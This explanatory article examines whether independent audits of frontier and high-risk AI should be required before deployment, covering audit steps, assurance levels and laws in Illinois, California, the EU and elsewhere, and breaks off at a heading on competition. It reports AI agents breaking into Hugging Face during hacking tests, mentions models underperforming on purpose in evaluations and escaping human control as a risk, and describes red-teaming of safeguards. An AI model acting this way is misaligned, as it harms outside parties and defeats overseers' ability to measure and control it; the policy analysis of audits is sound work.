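# Should independent audits of high-risk AI models be required before deployment?

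## What is an independent audit of an AI model?

In an independent audit of an AI model, an outside body with access to non-public information tests the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Accounting firms do this for company accounts, and testing laboratories do something similar for consumer goods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) stated in January that AI audits in the full sense did not yet exist, though a growing number of outside groups were testing models under private, voluntary contracts. By October, the governor of California had signed two laws about AI auditors, and nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

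### Audits, tests and licences

An audit differs from an evaluation, though people often use the two words interchangeably. An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Much of this testing is automated, often with a second language model marking the answers, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse.

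Evaluations and red-teaming produce facts about a model. An auditor uses these facts and must judge whether they support the developer's conclusions. Buck, who works at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls these two activities fact generation and evidence analysis in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. Tests for dangerous capabilities by METR, a non-profit evaluator, are fact generation. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models is evidence analysis. Buck thinks the two call for different skills, doubts that one organisation should do both, and complains that *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, conflates them. The complaint is fair about staffing, since skill at breaking into computer systems does not make someone good at weighing a safety argument. However, the paper does allow for a division of labour,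 with a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit.

A conformity assessment is the procedure in European product law by which a maker shows that a product meets legal requirements. The maker carries it out alone for some products and an approved outside body does so for others, so a completed assessment does not necessarily mean that an outsider has examined the product. A government licence is permission that a product must have before it can lawfully go on sale, whereas an audit ends in an opinion, which has only the force that a law or contract gives it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists American proposals for audits of particular uses, private "independent verification organizations" that certify models, assessors embedded inside the companies, and a government body that would approve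 systems before release.

Who does the checking also matters. The developer always checks first. Some developers may also set up an internal audit department separate from the product teams, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how one might be designed. Brundage and colleagues do not count such a department as independent. Shared Assessments' *Getting AI Right from the Start* advises customers to make their own enquiries before signing a contract, but customers see roughly what the supplier chooses to show them. Outside evaluators are freer to report unwelcome findings, but most have had no more access to the model than an ordinary user. An audit is meant to combine an outsider's freedom to report such findings with access close to an insider's.

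### High-risk models and forms of deployment

"High-risk" has two meanings in this debate. Sometimes it refers to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Brundage and colleagues define these as models no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests, so a model can stop qualifying as newer ones overtake it. Each law defines them differently. The worry is that anyone could use these models to help with, for example, a cyberattack or a weapon, or that the models could act on their own, such as by pursuing a goal that nobody gave them.

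At other times "high-risk" refers to a use. The European Union's AI Act applies the word to AI that helps decide who gets a loan, a social benefit or medical care, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes. The code of practice that accompanies the Act deals separately with general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risks". A small credit-scoring model that is incapable of writing a computer virus can still wrongly turn people down for loans. The two meanings overlap when a bank builds its loan tool on a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the bank's tool is then fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model, but that an audit of the model cannot replace checks on the particular use.

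Deployment means putting a model to use, which can happen well before the public sees it. A developer may use a new model inside the company to write code or run experiments. It may give access to selected customers (called staged access if wider release is to follow), or open the model to everyone through a website or programming interface. It may also publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to inputs. Anyone can then run and alter this open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Brundage and colleagues mostly leave open-weight models aside because they pose different problems for auditors.

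Harm can occur before any of these steps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. It was one of several attacks that AI systems carried out during such tests that year. An audit that looks only at the product about to go on sale would miss such an event, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company that develops it.

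### Flaws in software

The case for compulsory audits now relies heavily on what models can do to software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method or program for using that flaw. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, but it protects users only once they install it. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a patch, and then publishes the details. Some companies pay for such reports through bug bounties, and many hire penetration testers, who attack a system with the owner's consent. These practices all depend on makers and users keeping up with the people who find flaws. If AI speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them, the repair gap between the two widens, and a model that is excellent at finding flaws becomes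 a hazard until those flaws are fixed.

### One model, from scope to decision

Suppose a developer has trained a new frontier model that is noticeably better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities. The developer wants to release it publicly in four months and hires an auditor. The steps below follow the process that Brundage and colleagues propose, though few real audits have included all of them.

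**Scope.** The contract must first define what the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues name four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with the model and its data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The contract must also specify which systems the audit covers. The developer in this example has three versions of the model: a public one, one with fewer restrictions for a government customer, and one that its own engineers use with wide permissions. An auditor who examines only the public version may truthfully report that it is well controlled even though the main risk comes from another version.

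**Standard.** Next the auditor needs a standard to measure against, which could be the law, industry practice or the developer's own published safety policy. In this case, the policy might promise not to release a model that can write exploits for well-defended systems unless its safeguards withstand determined attack. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) had named the lack of accepted standards as a main barrier five years earlier. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed a draft standard on AI testing, but it is an overarching framework that leaves the choice of methods to others. For now, an auditor can say with more authority whether a developer kept its promises than whether they were good enough.

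**Access.** With black-box access, the auditor can send prompts and read the model's answers. White-box access also includes the weights and the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lies in between. If the model has hacking skills, the auditor will also want a version with the safeguards switched off, to see the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. Developers fear leaks, so the auditor may have to work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. A secure test environment should protect both sides, and also stop the developer from watching the tests and training the model to pass them.

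How much access auditors need is disputed. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors model versions, source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, as needed. Critics pointed out that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved, and that no assessor can read the staff's internal messages, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

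**Tests of capability.** To find out what the model can do, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests with the same prompts and scoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers, reports that this often reveals small but important problems, such as results that shift with a minor change of wording. The auditor also checks whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, developers often test hacking skill with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a specially prepared system, and the Forum advises reviewers to ask whether these show real offensive ability or just skill at solving puzzles. The auditor then runs new tests, and has to try hard to bring out the model's full ability, because a model may do badly when prompted clumsily or may underperform on purpose.

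An auditor tests a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. If tests show that the model can write working exploits, the frameworks that developers use require them to add safeguards and judge the remaining risk before deciding whether to deploy it. The auditor therefore switches the refusals, filters and account checks back on, and red-teamers try to get around them. The auditor also has to confirm that customers will receive this configuration, since loosening a filter or connecting a new tool can invalidate the result.

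**Security and governance.** A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters on the public product. The auditor therefore checks who can access the weights and how the company secures its computers. It also reads release checklists and records of decisions. It interviews staff about how those decisions were actually made, because the paperwork may well look perfect even if the safety team signed off after two days because the launch date was fixed.

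The developer reviews the draft findings and may correct factual errors or supply evidence the auditor overlooked. The auditor records each objection and the response to it, so that later readers can tell whether the company persuaded the auditor to drop a finding. The developer may also fix a fault and ask for another test. Patricia Paskov, who works on standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), described this cycle of testing, fixing and retesting to NPR.

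The final report states the audit's scope and any exclusions, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, and how confident the auditor is. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge the quality and limits of the work and, where feasible, for others to repeat it. In an audit, this aim conflicts with confidentiality. The board, and perhaps a regulator, may receive the full text, while the public gets a summary. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", a term not meant as an insult, because the auditor draws a public conclusion from private facts and readers have to trust that the auditor did so correctly.

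Unless a law requires otherwise, the developer decides whether to release the model as planned, strengthen the safeguards, release it first to a small group of software defenders, or wait. In September 2026, six large American companies pledged at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problem, one after three weeks of sending prompts to the model and the other after a year inside the company. To distinguish such audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table gives their January 2026 estimates.

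| Level | What the auditor examines | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Already feasible, with early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, for months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, incident records, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
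| AAL-3, high | All company activities, over several years | White-box access, training data, records of computing use, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, with hardware, continuously | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

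The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate deception. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 should hold up even against a well-funded, determined cheat, which is why Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000–600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, but they call these figures very uncertain.

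The scheme comes from people who want audits to become more common. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as more a think tank for making frontier audits happen than an auditor itself. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level, but acknowledges that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

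AAL-1 is the only level that auditors have clearly reached. OpenAI's arrangements of November 2026 resemble AAL-2 in some respects, since Apollo is to spend four months inside the company. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and each of the four groups has its own limited subject. None of them appears to have the company-wide view that a lead auditor at AAL-2 would need. A law that requires "an independent audit" without specifying a level might therefore be satisfied by three weeks of prompting the model and a review of the company's own documents.

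### Five choices for a legal requirement

A legislature that wants to require audits must decide whether to cover frontier models, consequential uses, or both, and a poorly chosen scope can make the law ineffective. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology cites research suggesting that its scope was too narrow to change much of what employers do.

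A law requiring audits has to say when they take place. "Before deployment" might mean before the public release or before the developer's own staff start using the model. The law must also deal with later updates to the model.

Legislators can write the audit standard into the statute, leave it to an expert body, or hold each company to its own safety policy. The last option is the quickest to apply, but it makes the audit easier to pass for companies that promise little.

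An audit can be done by a government institute, a licensed private auditor, or a firm that the developer picks and pays. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed both of the state's new laws on auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators now sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

Finally, the law must specify what happens after a bad result. If a bad result blocks release, the audit works much like a licence, and the auditor, or the regulator who acts on the report, needs a standard clear enough to justify stopping a product worth billions. If the auditor only reports the result, the developer can still release the model, but its customers, insurers and perhaps a court will know that it had been warned.

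## Who must already have AI models audited?

As of early December 2026, no American law makes an independent audit a condition of releasing a frontier model. Illinois will require the largest developers to have an annual audit from 2028, but does not tie the audit to any release. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that has not passed, would add verifiers licensed by the federal government. The European Union requires outside approval before some AI products go on sale, but lets the makers of most high-risk systems, including those that score loan applicants, assess their own systems. Since 2023, New York City has required an audit before employers use certain hiring software, but researchers who looked for the results found few.

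The table compares these rules by the five choices that face a legislature.

| Rule | What it covers | When | Standard | Who checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Yearly, from 2028 | The act and the developer's own safety framework | Private auditor hired by the developer | Developer publishes a redacted report and may still release |
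| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (laws) | Frontier developers | No audit | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | AI auditors | No audit; rules for auditors due by 2028 and 2029 | Criteria still to come | State-designated or registered auditors | Auditor may lose its status for misconduct |
| Virginia HB 797 (law) | A study of licensing auditors | No audit | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | "Large" frontier developers | Yearly | The developer's own framework, above a federal minimum | Private auditor hired by the developer | Developer publishes a redacted report |
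| FRONTIER Act, assessment (bill) | "Very large" frontier developers | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Federally licensed verifier | Corrective action; in an emergency, a government order to stop |
| EU AI Act (law, high-risk duties postponed) | High-risk uses | Before sale or use | The Act and technical standards | Usually the provider; an outside body for some biometric systems and regulated products | No sale until the system complies |
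| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Before release, with exceptions | The signatory's own risk criteria | Outside evaluators, alongside the developer | Developer decides; the Commission can intervene |
| New York City Local Law 144 (law) | Some hiring and promotion software | Within the year before use | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Independent auditor | Employer publishes the figures; no pass mark |

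### Illinois and its yearly audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. The version that the state Senate passed defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and applies the audit requirement to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Cooley's summary of the final act, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), gives the same thresholds. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

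Each year the developer must hire an outside auditor with experience of frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must hand over all material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's copy may also be redacted.

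The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework. The act requires this framework to cover, among other things, the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its protection of model weights, but does not set the thresholds. A developer could therefore choose very high thresholds, follow its framework fully and receive a clean report. The Senate's text also grants access to "materials" without mentioning the model itself, and it does not require the auditor to run any tests.

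The audit can also come long after release. If a developer releases a model in February 2028 and its auditor reports in December, the model will have been in public use for ten months, and the audit may cover it only as one item in a review of the company's whole year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must publish a transparency report before or at release, summarising its own assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of any involvement by outside evaluators. A developer that involved no outside evaluators would have to disclose this but could still release the model.

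The act also has a gap in software security. It covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Senate's text lists three ways a model could contribute: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and escape from human control. If a person directs a model to find vulnerabilities and then attacks a hospital network, the case does not obviously fit any of these. The FRONTIER Act's otherwise similar definition adds cyber weapons to the first item, which closes most of the gap.

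Illinois's requirements also cover a company's internal use of its models. In the Senate's text, to deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company that runs a new model only on its own computers has not deployed it. The company's framework must still explain how it manages the risks of internal use, and the auditor checks compliance with that framework. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Illinois also requires an anonymous internal channel for employees' reports, with monthly updates to the person who made one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

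Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, and people harmed by a model cannot sue under it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the act's most significant departure from the California and New York laws, on which Illinois modelled much of the text.

### California, New York and Virginia

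California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely on disclosure, and neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine). SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out the law, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. The report defends the approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules, but says California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

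California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show technical competence, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The law does not require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

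SB 813 gives developers an incentive to have their AI systems audited. If someone sues over harm from a system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That evidence might help the developer, or the plaintiff if the audit found faults that the developer ignored. Nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give it.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how legislators softened the bill. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit.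 It also replaces a second 12-month rule, about past employment, with a more general ban on compromising relationships.

Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to investigate the licensing of private AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Of Virginia, California and Illinois, only Illinois has required developers to commission audits. The Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California bills, presents the three states as building a common foundation, which is a fair description of where they may be heading.

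### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would go much further than Illinois. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would require anyone who trains a frontier model, again defined by 10²⁶ operations, to publish a report with each new model. A "large" developer would also need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework. A "very large" developer would need both, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

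The bill measures a developer's size by its revenue and its spending on AI development over three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, and a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Because the bill combines a spending test with a low revenue test, its yearly audit would cover a heavily funded laboratory with few customers, which Illinois's revenue-only test would exclude.

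The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois wording but improves on it in two ways. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems as well as documents. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could no longer pass the audit with a framework that promises almost nothing.

The licensed verifier has the harder task of deciding whether the developer's framework and practices are adequate, which no American law yet requires an outsider to do. The bill defines adequate as reducing risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. There is no accepted method for quantifying either the benefits or the risk. A verifier that expected a model to cure diseases could accept a risk of disaster that a more sceptical one would refuse. Under the bill, verifiers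 largely choose their own methods, which they propose in a plan when they apply for a licence. An Under Secretary of Commerce must then find every element of the plan adequate.

The verifier reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information or an unexpected capability undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must report again within seven days. The assessments also cover the developer's internal use of its models. The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict, because they can lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless they had spotted the problem and the developer ignored their advice. But they would be almost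 immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe.

None of this links the timing of audits to model releases. A very large developer could receive a satisfactory report in March, release a much stronger model in April and wait until September for the next regular report. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a substantial change to a model, but would have to know about the change and choose to act. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals possible. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day and, if the breach was wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison.

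Even if Congress passed the bill now, the first licensed assessment might not begin until 2028. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first verifier with room for a client is licensed.

In return for these duties, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Illinois's audit requirement clearly falls into the second area. The ban on enforcement suggests that the sponsors meant to include existing laws, though a state might argue that those impose nothing new. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the override of state law in an earlier draft, from June, might cover all three state frontier laws. States could still regulate businesses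 that use AI, so rules on hiring software could remain in force. California's register might also remain, since its duties fall on auditors and the override protects developers.

The override may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which strengthens Trahan's position from January. But the present bill lapses when this Congress ends, so she will have to introduce it again, and President Trump could veto whatever passes.

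### Federal reviews, interventions and a pledge

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. A few days before Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The government may learn a good deal about a model from such a review, but a developer can legally release the model even if it declines the review or dislikes the outcome.

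The line between voluntary and compulsory has been less clear in practice. Critics described the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the limits placed on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that year as licensing without a published standard. The criticism does not depend on whether either model was dangerous. If officials can hold back a model without first saying what they measure, developers cannot prepare, auditors have nothing to test against, and outsiders cannot tell whether competitors would face the same rule.

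The FRONTIER Act addresses this complaint. Its emergency procedure would become the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, apply any assessment methods the department had published, and grant the developer a quick hearing on request. The developer could challenge a final order in court. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so the standard that critics found lacking might still not exist.

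The six companies that signed the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge on outside auditors, also promised internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that abandoned the pledge would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

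### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an audit before deployment, though in fewer cases than its reputation suggests. Every high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Under Article 43, who carries out the assessment depends on how the system will be used.

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts, providers follow a procedure called internal control. They check their own quality management and technical documentation against the Act and declare that the system complies, with no outside body involved. A small credit-scoring model that wrongly turns people down for loans can therefore reach European banks without independent examination.

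Biometrics, such as remote face recognition, is the exception. If the provider has fully applied recognised European technical standards, it can choose between internal control and an outside assessor, known as a notified body. If such standards do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. Delays in completing the standards therefore lead to more outside checks, but the requirement largely disappears once the standards are complete.

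AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, goes through the existing procedure for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added. For medical devices, a notified body, which is an independent assessor, must assess almost everything above the lowest risk class. AI that helps to diagnose cancer will therefore usually need an independent assessment before it reaches a hospital.

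When a notified body assesses a system under the AI Act's own procedure, in Annex VII, it examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation. It can also have access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. If it refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Among the rules compared here, this is the clearest case of an outside body having both extensive access to a system and the power to block its sale, but it applies to narrow systems whose purpose the provider has declared in advance.

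The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

A separate part of the Act covers frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, test it as an attacker would and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require an outsider to do any of this.

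The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that shows companies one way to comply, fills part of the gap. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to their own testing, as part of the risk assessment they complete before release. Signatories don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks they have already assessed and accepted. They can also go without them if they searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

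For a new frontier model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor, this is the closest any Western rule comes to outside scrutiny before release. It is not a full independent audit, because the evaluators test the model but the developer draws the conclusion. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did when the Code appeared, and show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw it, with fines for a provider that does not comply. The Commission would normally use these powers after release.

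### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no law requiring audits of frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release, but by agreement with the developers, who grant access and decide whether to release the model.

China requires more before release and checks for different things. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, officials test the service before it opens to the public, so the filing resembles a licence. National guidance lets the company do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor, so an independent audit is optional even in China. Much of the assessment concerns whether the service produces politically forbidden or otherwise unlawful content, and it provides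 little evidence of whether the model could, for example, write exploits.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the only American rule in the table that requires an independent audit before use. It applies to software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

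The audit consists mostly of calculating an "impact ratio" for each group by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor divides the share of the group's candidates whom the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the women's ratio is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 may keep using the tool once it has published the figure, although it might well face a discrimination claim under other laws.

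About six months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). The students found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%).

More than nine in ten employers in the study posted nothing, but the study cannot show how many of them broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly: the tool's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets the definition. One that has posted nothing may be ignoring the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply because a recruiter also looks at the score. Wright and colleagues call this "null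 compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

A second study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with the new audits. It concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of auditing. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled these questions among themselves. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each problem was, but they help to explain the low numbers in the larger study.

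The city did little to find out more. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The low number is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

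Part of this failure would not carry over to frontier models. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use computing power and money to define which developers are covered, so a company with $20 billion in revenue cannot decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. Only a handful of developers qualify, and officials can easily keep a list of them. But weak enforcement could carry over. Neither the Illinois attorney general nor the Commerce Department will learn much from an audit report unless someone on the staff can recognise a poor one, and the Comptroller's comparison suggests how much an office can miss without that skill.

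## Why make audits compulsory?

The argument for compulsory audits of frontier models has four premises. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no contract with its developer. Only the developer knows enough to warn them. A developer that audits carefully loses time to one that doesn't. And a company can withdraw a voluntary promise to be careful. If all four are true, neither customers nor competition will produce enough outside checking, so the law has to require it. Events in 2026 support each premise, but they also suggest that merely requiring developers to hire an auditor would achieve less than supporters hope.

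### Harm to outsiders

A customer who is unhappy with a model can cancel the contract. Hugging Face had no such option when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, because it had no part in the test that led to the attack. The attack involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). High-risk uses raise the same problem. Someone turned down for a loan by a bank's software has usually never dealt with the firm that wrote the software.

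Harm to outsiders justifies some legal intervention, but not necessarily an audit. A law that makes developers pay for the damage gives them a reason to prevent it. Audits have an advantage over such a law when the damage could exceed what the developer could pay, or when the victims could not prove who caused it.

### Facts that only the developer has

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI was in a far better position to find out who. The case supports the premise, although for several days the developer didn't know either. An auditor who only interviewed OpenAI's staff during that time would not have learned who was responsible, but one with access to the agents' logs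 might have.

Outsiders also lack people and equipment. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

The premise is weaker for models already on sale, since anyone can query them, and weaker still for open-weight models, whose internals researchers can examine. For high-risk uses, much depends on whether people know that software was involved, and rejected job applicants in New York City rarely knew.

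### Competition and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

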